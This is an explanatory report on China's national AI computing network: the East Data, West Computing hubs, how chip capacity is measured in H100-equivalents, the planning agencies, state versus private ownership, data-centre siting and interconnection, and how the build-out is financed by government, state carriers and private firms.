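# China's public computing infrastructure and the overlap of state and private enterprise in Chinese AI

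## Background: computing power, public money and the Chinese state

China's public computing infrastructure is a network of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). The central government plans it, and state funds, local governments and state-owned telecom carriers help pay for it. The main building programme, East Data, West Computing, began in 2022 and places data centres in regional hubs, many of them in the energy-rich west, to serve users in the east. The government also wants to connect centres with different owners so that customers can use them as one system. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for stronger central planning and intensive, efficient use of this national network during a tour of Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026, according to China Daily's *全国一体化算力网 national integrated computing power network* (2026).

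Private companies play a large part in the public computing system. They supply chips, run their own data centres inside the state's hubs, and use capacity that the state subsidises. This makes it hard to tell how large the public system is, or where the state ends and private business begins. Official capacity totals are big but difficult to interpret, and many legally private firms have the state as an investor, a customer or both.

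### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the usual layout as corridors of dozens or hundreds of tall racks, each holding several dozen computers along with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. In an AI data centre, specialised chips do most of the arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video-game images, which performs many simple calculations at once.

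Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a data centre's electricity use into nested layers: the GPUs, the servers that house them, the switches and management machines that connect the servers, and the facility itself, with its lighting, cooling and electrical losses. A whole centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, so cheap electricity matters a good deal to whoever picks the site.

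A campus in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of scale. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began there in October 2023 and the first AI building opened in June 2025. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts for computing equipment and a capital cost of about $6.4 billion. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, owns the chips. The dates and figures are estimates based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. For example, analysts judged that one building was open based partly on its spinning fans and the cars parked outside.

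AI developers compete for chips because more computing power generally produces a better model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical, and a developer can keep rivals from using the ones it holds. Training a leading model can require thousands of chips, and a few companies dominate several steps in their manufacture. Demand has also grown very fast. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and that GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion.

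In China the shortage is worse, because US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Davies and Vipra find that the controls tend to hurt start-ups more than large firms, which can stockpile chips. Domestic chips fill only part of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, described a similar weakness in 2025, when he told customers that manufacturing on the Chinese mainland would lag for a relatively long time. Software is a further handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese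 developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek matched leading models with far less compute. The race for chips continued, since more efficient training lets a developer do more with the same hardware. Xu, whose company Huawei sells chips and so has an interest in the matter, thought advanced AI would still need enormous computing power, especially in China.

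### Operations, precision and the H100-equivalent

Chips are usually measured by how many arithmetic operations they can perform per second. For floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle fractions, the unit is FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOPS, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, equates 1 EFLOPS with the output of about 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops. Chinese sources often shorten PFLOPS to "P". For example, 廉 (2026), in an article on the National Bureau of Statistics website, puts Hohhot's capacity at more than 125,000 P, or 125 EFLOPS.

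Chinese usage also separates computing power by purpose. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, divides it into general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing. "Intelligent" computing is the official term for capacity built for AI, which accounts for 96% of the Hohhot figure.

These totals mean little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits (FP64). AI can work with less precise numbers, so developers use 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or even 4 bits (FP4), which chips process faster. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, rated Huawei's Ascend 950 chip at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei plans to join 8,192 of these chips into one machine, which would have a total of about 8 EFLOPS in FP8 or 16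 EFLOPS in FP4.

To add up unlike chips, analysts need a common precision and a common yardstick. Many use the H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent in terms of peak 8-bit operations:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

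The H100-equivalent uses "dense" figures throughout, which exclude the speedup from sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. The H100's dense figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the 3,958 trillion that NVIDIA advertises with sparsity.

The Ascend 910C, one of the chips at the Hohhot campus, shows how the calculation works and how uncertain its inputs can be. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that a 910C performs 1,500 to 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equivalent to nearly 0.8 of an H100. It estimates that Huawei produced roughly 600,000 of them in 2025, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The paper found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it doubled the chip's 16-bit rating. For the older 910B, quoted 16-bit ratings range from 280 to 400 trillion operations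 per second, depending on the variant.

By the same method, the whole Hohhot campus held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, or 160 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision and about half that at 16-bit. Precision also matters when converting EFLOPS to chips, since a total of 125 EFLOPS corresponds to about 63,000 H100s if the figure is 8-bit and 126,000 if it is 16-bit.

Peak arithmetic is also a crude guide to a chip's practical performance, as Epoch AI acknowledges. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which applies this method to China, likewise warns against relying on FLOPS alone. For example, the Ascend 950 rates at only half an H100, well below the older 910C. But it can exchange data with neighbouring chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C, which matters a lot when thousands of chips train one model together.

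### Public compute

In *Computing Commons*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra define public compute loosely, as initiatives that "use government funds to provide particular groups with access to compute resources". The definition covers a city that buys servers for a university and one that pays part of a start-up's bill at a private cloud company, because public money is used in both cases. It does not depend on who owns the machines. Ownership does matter to some campaigners. Common Wealth, a British think tank, argues that the public should own AI itself.

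Davies and Vipra sort existing schemes into four forms:

| Form | What public money supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Large public machines for many kinds of work, from physics to AI | US Department of Energy supercomputers |
| AI-focused | Public machines designed around AI workloads, usually with GPUs | Britain's AI Research Resource |
| Decentralised | Networks of smaller facilities across regions, under public or private ownership | China's municipally owned data centres |
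| Market-based | Vouchers or subsidies for renting commercial capacity | India's compute vouchers |

The "decentralised" category refers to a system's layout and to who carries out the work, so it can include one with strong central planning, such as China's. Chinese cities and provinces develop their own centres with considerable autonomy within a national framework, and companies lead some projects while governments lead others. In this scheme, direct provision usually means a small number of large national facilities.

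Chinese cities also hand out computing vouchers, a market-based form of provision. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) puts the discount for start-ups and researchers at 40 to 50%. According to 廉, Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan of computing vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund. The vouchers count as public compute even when a company spends them in a privately owned centre. A year's worth equals about 0.1% of the estimated cost of Huawei's campus in the same city.

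Davies and Vipra cite China as evidence that national coordination and local autonomy can work together, but they doubt whether decentralised provision can succeed at national scale with very large investments. Neither judgement should be given much weight on its own, because they list no interviewee from a Chinese institution and so rely on documents and on experts elsewhere for their account of China.

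### Who does what

Eight kinds of actor recur.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning ministry and oversees the siting of the regional hubs.
- The National Data Administration (NDA) coordinates data policy and the national computing network. It dates from October 2023, ranks just below a ministry and answers to the NDRC, according to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*.
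- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and steers industrial policy, including standards for connecting data centres.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the state's shareholder in most of the large companies that belong to the central government. Provinces and cities have their own versions.
- Provincial and city governments provide land, subsidies and vouchers, and often invest through companies that they own.
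- The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run the networks and build data centres of their own.
- The large private technology companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei, build data centres, develop AI models and in several cases design chips.
- AI start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu develop models and need a great deal of computing power to do it.

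The agencies' responsibilities overlap. The NDA's founding text, in DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), gives it the overall planning of the digital economy, which includes much of what MIIT already did. The agencies often issue documents together. The NDRC, the NDA and MIIT jointly compiled the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIIT heads the six bodies behind a 2023 plan to expand computing power, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, also translated by CSET. SASAC is another of the six, which matters because it can press the carriers to invest as their shareholder, while MIIT can press them only as their regulator. A later plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link most of the country's public computing resources under common standards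 by 2028, and cites one NDRC document and one MIIT document as its basis.

### State-owned, mixed-ownership and private companies

Chinese law classifies companies mainly by who controls them. A state-owned enterprise is one that a central or local government body controls through ownership. The state may own all or most of it. Under rules that SASAC and the finance ministry issued in 2016, a company can also qualify with a state stake of half or less if the state body is the largest shareholder and actually controls the company through its charter or an agreement with other owners.

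"Mixed ownership" is a policy term for a company with both state and non-state shareholders, regardless of which side controls it. In 2017, for example, the Shanghai-listed arm of China Unicom, a state carrier, sold shares to a group of investors that included the private technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The state kept control, and Unicom remained a state-owned enterprise.

Whether a company is legally private depends on who controls it. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 covers businesses that Chinese citizens control, through a controlling shareholding or by other means, even if the state owns some of the shares. Suppose a city fund buys 10% of an AI start-up whose founder keeps control. The start-up has mixed ownership but is still legally private. If the fund instead became the largest shareholder, with 35% and an agreement that let it direct the company, the start-up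 could count as state-controlled, even though private investors would still own most of the shares.

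## How the national computing network is planned

Both state-controlled and private companies build data centres within a framework that Chinese agencies have set out in a series of documents since 2020. These documents require officials to "build" or "deploy" some things but only to "encourage", "explore" or "study" others, and few items include both a number and a date.

### The launch of East Data, West Computing

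The NDRC first wrote about processing eastern data in the west in March 2020, and a pilot began that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces how the idea then became national policy. In May 2021, the NDRC proposed a full launch. In July, a three-year plan for data centres set goals through 2023, including 200 EFLOPS of national computing power, 60% of rack space in use and network delay below 20 milliseconds.

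On 17 February 2022 the government gave notice to begin building eight regional hubs and ten clusters of large data centres. The notice set no completion date, but the NDA has since named 2029 as the year when the main national data infrastructure should be complete. The programme set efficiency limits using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. New centres had to have a PUE below 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west, compared with a national average of 1.5 in 2021.

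### Plans to expand and connect it

In October 2023, the six agencies led by MIIT set a target of 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, including 105 EFLOPS (35%) of intelligent computing, according to CSET's translation of their action plan. Latency between important facilities was to be at most 1 millisecond within a city and 5 milliseconds within the hubs. The agencies also wanted closer scrutiny of new projects in areas that had filled less than half of their racks.

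In much of the rest of the plan, the agencies encourage local governments to write their own plans and to offer cheap computing to small firms and research institutes. They also encourage banks to lend and builders to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. The English text has "we must" in front of nearly every task, including "we must encourage", so readers can't use the phrase to tell how firm a task is. The plan contains no penalty for missing a target.

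MIIT's interconnection plan of May 2025, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect existing computing resources. By 2026 the ministry wants common standards, identifiers and rules, along with platforms that link the public computing resources of the leading companies. By 2028 it wants most public computing resources nationwide to be connected in a standard way. "Public" here appears to include capacity that companies sell to outside customers, so it covers more than government-funded computing.

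In the plan, the ministry tells officials to set up a national platform and run pilots in "M" regions and "N" industries, placeholders for numbers it had not fixed. It only encourages the telecom carriers to widen their links and the chip and server makers to adopt faster protocols. The plan has no budget, and the ministry tells those responsible to seek support from local governments.

### The targets for 2030

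The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) sets the general direction. According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), the plan's instructions on computing are to push East Data, West Computing further, build facilities in several tiers and establish the integrated national network. The March 2026 draft, *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), places infrastructure in the part on industry, after chapters on traditional industries, emerging industries and services.

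In April 2026, China raised the priority of computing by making it one of "six networks", together with water, power grids, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) calls this a "top-level decision". The government aims to finish the programme by 2030. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) expects computing to depend mainly on corporate investment, while bonds and state policy banks pay for projects such as flood control.

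MIIT issued its five-year plan for the information and communications industry on 7 September 2026. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) reports 13 main indicators, including intelligent computing capacity, which is to rise from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. In the full Chinese text, MIIT calls for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and more chips, network links of at least 400 gigabits per second, and greater efforts to make facilities work with Chinese chips. It also encourages direct power lines from renewable plants to data centres and wants to "explore" computing in space. The table of indicators does not mark any target as binding or divide the national total among provinces.

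Growing from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years requires an increase of about 44% a year. Capacity is growing much faster. It reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Reaching the target from that level would require growth of about 37% a year. Either the planners expect a sharp slowdown or they chose a target they were confident of beating.

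The second possibility has a precedent. The 2023 plan implied 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2025, and MIIT now puts the 2025 figure at 15 times that. Some of the gap may come from a change in numerical precision, since Hanso gives the older target in 32-bit terms and the new plan does not specify a precision.

### Hubs, clusters and zones

Officials call the present layout "8+10+3", after its eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply. A hub is a region, and a cluster is a place within it where large data centres are concentrated.

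| Hub | Clusters | Part of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | East |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | East |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | West |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | West |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | West |
| Gansu | Qingyang | West |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | West |

The eight hubs held more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to People's Daily. This concentration is deliberate. Guo Mingjun, of a research centre under the NDRC, told the newspaper that centralised development is a defining feature of the network, and called the result a national "reservoir" of computing power.

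The three zones are a newer addition, meant to address a mismatch between power supply and computing demand. Western hubs rely mainly on wind and solar power, whose output varies with the weather, while demand for computing has its own peaks. A project in Zhongwei illustrates how the two can be coordinated. In May 2026 the state power company China Datang connected a 500-megawatt solar station directly to a data centre there, bypassing the main grid. The company expects the station to generate 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of only about 110 megawatts, and wind power supplies the data centre when the panels are idle.

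### Why Inner Mongolia attracts data centres

Inner Mongolia illustrates the siting argument. According to Xinhua, renewable electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and the network delay to Beijing is no more than 5 milliseconds. The climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in the region.

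Cheap power is an advantage for a data centre full of expensive AI chips, but not a decisive one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus in Hohhot has about 170 megawatts of computing equipment. At full load and a PUE of 1.2, the campus would use about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly 625 million yuan. If the price were 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour higher, the annual bill would rise by about 180 million yuan, or about 0.4% of the campus's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion.

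Cooling also affects the electricity bill. At the 2021 national average PUE of 1.5, the campus would need a quarter more electricity for the same computing, so a cold climate saves about as much as a price cut of 0.07 yuan.

Land is the other attraction. Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) reports more than 30 data centres under construction within a three-kilometre radius at Horinger, the Hohhot cluster. AI centres are bulkier than older ones. In Zhongwei, builders have raised the standard floor height of server rooms from about 5 metres to 7.5, partly to fit the cables, because AI servers there need more than 200 times as many optical fibres as traditional ones.

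Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through glass fibre, and Hohhot is roughly 400 kilometres from Beijing, so no equipment could bring the delay between them much below 2 milliseconds each way. Switches and indirect routes account for the rest of the delay.

A large model can be trained far from its developer. The chips exchange data constantly, but only within one site, and the developer sends in the training data and collects the finished model weeks later. Film rendering is similar. Remote surgery is at the other extreme. In People's Daily, the head of a data standards working group compares it to an ambulance that needs the emergency lane. The 2023 plan lists factory control, financial trading, smart power grids and cloud games among the uses that need computing close by.

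Answering users' requests with a trained model, known as inference, falls between the two. At a hospital in Jingzhou, in Hubei province, a radiologist uploads CT scans and gets a preliminary AI assessment in under ten seconds. China Mobile's Hubei branch advertises a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan, the provincial capital, and the national hubs, about a thousandth of that wait. For this kind of job, the line's capacity probably matters more than its length, because the images are large. Delay matters more for an application that sends hundreds of requests one after another, because each request adds to the total wait.

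The government therefore also wants smaller facilities near users, an arrangement that MIIT's 2026 plan describes as "hub, region and edge" tiers. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres. They serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and meet the capital's demand for real-time computing, according to *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026).

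### Connecting the centres

The computing network carries data and tasks to wherever the chips are. Officials like to compare it to a power grid, although a grid carries electricity to the user. Computing time is also less interchangeable than electricity, because an hour on one company's chip may be useless for a program written for another's.

The 2025 interconnection plan starts with a common catalogue. Each pool of computing gets a code recording its owner, industry, location, type and specification, so that software can search across providers. Providers must then accept the same commands and communication protocols so that customers don't have to adapt their programs for each one. A national committee on data standards has issued nine technical documents for the network, and the head of one of its working groups says the documents largely complete the framework.

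MIIT wants data centres to speed up their links by adopting remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory with little work by either processor. Between cities, the main constraint is line capacity. Moving 100 terabytes of training data takes more than nine days at 1 gigabit per second, but about half an hour at 400.

Lines are also expensive. Hanso puts the rent for a private 1-gigabit line at about 160,000 yuan a month, and transmission can make up 75% of the total cost of some tasks. Some routes are indirect. Data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou and then back south-east to Xi'an before it reaches the coast. For jobs that move a lot of data, these charges can cancel out the savings on land and electricity.

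Scheduling software decides where each task runs, so it needs data on which chips are free. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform that tracks the ten clusters and some centres elsewhere. In June 2026 it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total. Tracking a data centre's workload isn't enough to send it a job, because the owner still has to agree and the price has to suit both sides.

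The hardest technical problem is combining chips from different makers. AI programs rely on a limited set of mathematical operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and each chip maker supplies its own code for them, so a model written for Nvidia chips must be converted before it can run on Huawei's. The Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, an industry body that Hanso cites, found that western centres could not run some tasks from the east because the hardware or software did not match.

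To address this, MIIT's 2025 plan proposes a shared library of these operations and an operating system that can train one model across 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different makes. Such training is difficult even when the code runs, because the chips normally have to finish each step together and the slowest delay the rest.

By June 2026 this effort had produced more than 70 transmission corridors between hubs and key regions, and the government had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes. These figures do not show how much traffic the corridors carry or whether the approved nodes are working. Xinwen Lianbo acknowledges, in an otherwise enthusiastic report, that east-west fibre is struggling to keep pace with the growth in computing capacity. The new backbone cables that carriers are laying along high-speed railways have 16 times the capacity of the previous generation.

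CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* describes MIIT's goal for 2028 as a fully connected network that users can draw on much like an electrical grid. The Chinese text states the goal more cautiously, as "basically" achieving standard connections and "gradually" forming such a network.

Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, gives an even more cautious timeline, with three stages, in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first stage, listing the country's computing resources in one live database, is about 70% complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network will coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating firms, but it will not serve the public. The third, in which tasks move freely between providers, and users neither know nor care where they run, could take one or two decades. Gao's laboratory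 is building the system, so this estimate deserves more weight than the official date.

### From central targets to local projects

Central agencies choose the hubs and set national totals, while provinces and cities arrange for the data centres to be built. After the 2022 launch, each hub set up a leading group, and senior provincial officials head the groups in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze River Delta. Local governments then set their own targets and look for carriers and technology companies to build the centres.

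Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when it won approval as a hub site in 2021. Hanso puts its computing capacity at 50 EFLOPS by the end of 2024, with a target of 100 for the end of 2025. Capacity later passed 110 EFLOPS. Plans for 2026 include 22 new data centre buildings, and officials expect more than 200 EFLOPS by the end of that year.

Local targets can be far more ambitious than national ones. For 2025, Guizhou aimed for 150 EFLOPS, Qingyang for 100 and Horinger for 79. Those three targets total 329 EFLOPS, more than the 300 that the 2023 plan set for the whole country, although the figures may not use the same precision. Zhongwei's target is 800 EFLOPS by 2027 at 16-bit precision, while the whole surrounding region of Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Hanso considers Zhongwei's target unfeasible but confirms that it appears in government documents.

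National totals therefore do little to restrain local governments. The closer scrutiny in the 2023 plan is one attempt to do so. To avoid rewarding empty buildings, Zhongwei has also tried paying incentives to builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment.

Cities outside the eight hubs build computing centres too. Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, has few universities or research institutes, but its cool climate and hydropower keep its computing centre's costs down. A satellite company has put a ground station next to the centre so that it can process its data there.

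### Where the agencies overlap

The NDRC, the NDA and MIIT have separate responsibilities, but their work often overlaps. In 2023, for example, the NDRC issued a document on building the national network, separate from the six-agency plan led by MIIT.

The NDA's and MIIT's roles overlap most clearly in monitoring. The NDA is preparing a national monitoring and scheduling platform for full deployment, and MIIT has a "China computing power platform" for much the same purpose. In September 2026, MIIT announced that coordinated monitoring now covered the whole country, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports. Both agencies also publish national capacity figures. In October 2026 a fourth body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, called for faster construction of the network in its own five-year plan, *国家信息化"十五五"规划*.

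The Straits Times lists coordination between departments among the difficulties facing the six networks. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that three questions still have to be settled in practice: how to schedule computing resources, how to share the benefits, and whether the computing network needs a single scheduling authority.

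## Who pays for the data centres, and who builds and runs them

The national plans for computing set targets but seldom come with a budget, so each data centre needs its own financing. This often combines central and local government debt with money from state investment funds, the telecom carriers, banks and private investors. The carriers and the state-owned banks are businesses that the state controls, so any estimate of the state's share depends on how one counts them.

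### Where the money comes from

The central government raises money for particular purposes by selling special treasury bonds. The "ultra-long" kind typically runs for more than ten years. That suits a building or a power line better than an AI chip, which may be obsolete while the government is still paying interest on the bond.

Provincial governments sell bonds too, within limits that Beijing sets. They normally expect to repay special-purpose bonds from the project's own income, such as rent for server space. Cities also pay for data centres from their budgets, or have a city-owned company borrow the money, which keeps the debt off the city's books. Either way, the local government bears much of the risk that the data centre won't find enough customers.

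State investment funds buy shares in projects or companies and can sell them later. Many are government guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investors. Some state funds also hold stakes in AI developers.

The carriers invest from their own income, banks lend, and private companies spend their profits or sell shares. Alibaba, for example, raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August 2026 and said it would spend it all on AI, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

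This table uses invented amounts to show how much the definition of public money matters. In the example, a city-owned company builds a data centre for 1 billion yuan.

| Source | Amount (million yuan) | Public in the narrow sense? | Public in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special treasury bonds | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Local-government bonds and budget | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| State investment fund | 100 | Yes | Yes |
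| State carrier | 150 | No | Yes |
| Loan from a state-owned bank | 400 | No | Yes |
| Private investor | 50 | No | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** | **950** |

The narrow definition covers money from government bodies and their funds. The broad one also includes money from state-controlled companies and banks. Davies and Vipra's definition of public compute refers to "government funds", so it is closer to the narrow one.

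The argument for the broad definition is that the state can direct these companies. China Mobile's state-owned parent holds 68.67% of the listed company, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (中国移动, 2026). China has also used state-owned companies to build infrastructure that the market would not have built. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes how the central government ordered long-distance power lines from the west, left state-owned companies to bear the cost and made eastern provinces take the electricity. One 1,287-mile line took less than three years to build. However, the RAND researchers chose cases that were well documented in English and tied to national strategy, so their examples can't show how often such projects disappoint.

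However, the carriers have outside shareholders and pay dividends, and borrowers have to repay bank loans. China Mobile had 53.9 billion yuan of free cash flow after capital spending in the first half of 2026, so it doesn't need a grant to build a data centre. It is therefore better to use the narrow definition to estimate what the programme costs taxpayers, and the broad definition to estimate how much investment the state can steer.

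Official totals are also hard to interpret because they often include investment "drawn in" by a project as well as direct investment. Chinese officials counted about 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment in the eight hubs by mid-2024, and several times that amount drawn in. For a hypothetical project, an official might report 400 million yuan of direct public investment and 600 million drawn in, even if some of the other investors would have built a data centre anyway.

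Investment totals leave out some government support, such as electricity subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large facilities that use Chinese chips, according to *China's AI compute centers*, a summary by the consultancy Sinolytics (Tao, 2025). For a campus like Huawei's in Hohhot, with an estimated power bill of 625 million yuan a year, the full subsidy would save about 310 million yuan.

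### What the headline totals cover

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres across the country. This total, the best-known figure for the national programme, excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Most of the money would come from government debt, including ultra-long special treasury bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital supplying the rest. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said that it was at an early stage and that details could change.

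Bloomberg's sources also gave a larger figure of at least 5 trillion yuan, which includes the cost of integrating the power grid with the computing network. More than half of that would therefore be spent on things other than the data centres and their communications links.

MIIT's September 2026 plan for the information and communications industry puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, China Daily reports. Information infrastructure also includes mobile networks and fibre lines. Both this figure and the 2 trillion probably include data centres, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

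| Total | Period | What it covers | Main exclusion or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan, officials in January 2025 | Five years | All investment that officials expected the data infrastructure programme to bring about | Split between public and private money |
| 2 trillion yuan, Bloomberg in June 2026 | Five years | Data centres and the links between them | Excludes spending by private firms |
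| At least 5 trillion yuan, Bloomberg in June 2026 | Five years | The same network plus the power grid | How much grid work would happen anyway |
| 3.8 trillion yuan, MIIT in September 2026 | To the end of 2030 | All information infrastructure | Share for data centres |

The January 2025 figure comes from *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a rebuttal published a day after the Bloomberg story by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. Trivium points out that the NDRC, the NDA and MIIT had issued guidelines for national data infrastructure 18 months earlier. At the launch, officials projected that the programme would drive total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium also considers the amount small, at roughly $60 billion a year against $760 billion of capital spending by the largest US cloud companies in 2026.

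Trivium is right that the number was not new, but one figure may be a forecast of all the investment a programme will bring about, and the other a plan for mainly state-funded spending. The June report also included details that matter more than the total, such as the mix of funding and a target for Chinese technology.

The comparison with the United States is less fair, because it compares a Chinese total that excludes private firms with a US total that covers only private firms. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and Alibaba spent 118 billion between April and September, about $42 billion together. Adding that to one year of the state plan gives a little over $100 billion, which still excludes ByteDance, Huawei and other private firms. Data centres also cost less to build in China because labour, components and construction are cheaper. The US companies are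 still far ahead, but the gap is much smaller than the nearly thirteenfold difference in Trivium's comparison.

The exclusion of private firms may also explain a disagreement about who pays. The Straits Times expects computing to depend mainly on corporate investment, while Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from government debt and state funds. Both could be right if the state pays for most of its own network while companies pay for most of the country's computing.

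### What the companies are spending

The three state carriers are cutting their overall capital spending and moving money from phone networks to computing. China Mobile plans to spend 9.5% less overall in 2026 than in 2025, but 62.4% more on computing, according to *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning). Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) describes a similar shift at China Telecom, and China Daily (2026) describes one at China Unicom.

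| Carrier | Planned capital spending, 2026 (billion yuan) | Of which computing (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6 | 37.8 |
| China Telecom | 73 | About 25.5 (implied) |
| China Unicom | About 50 | At least 17.5 |
| **All three** | **About 260** | **More than 80.8** |

The combined computing figure comes from KrASIA's *ZTE redraws growth strategy beyond telecoms as AI demand builds*, a promotional article for ZTE, which sells equipment to the carriers. The China Telecom figure is the combined figure minus those of the other two carriers. It looks plausible, as it would be 35% of the company's plan, up from around a quarter in 2025.

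China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on computing in the first half of 2026, about 41% of its annual plan. 钛媒体's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026) reports that this was 6.5 billion more than a year earlier, while spending on the communications network fell by 4.1 billion. Accounts of the company's total capital spending for the half-year range from 59.2 billion to 61 billion yuan.

Private spending is much larger. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, about as much as the three carriers together plan to spend on computing in the whole year. This was 527% more than a year earlier, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026). Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, down from 67.8 billion in the previous one. Together the two companies spent 132 billion yuan in the quarter, while the 2 trillion yuan plan averages 100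 billion a quarter.

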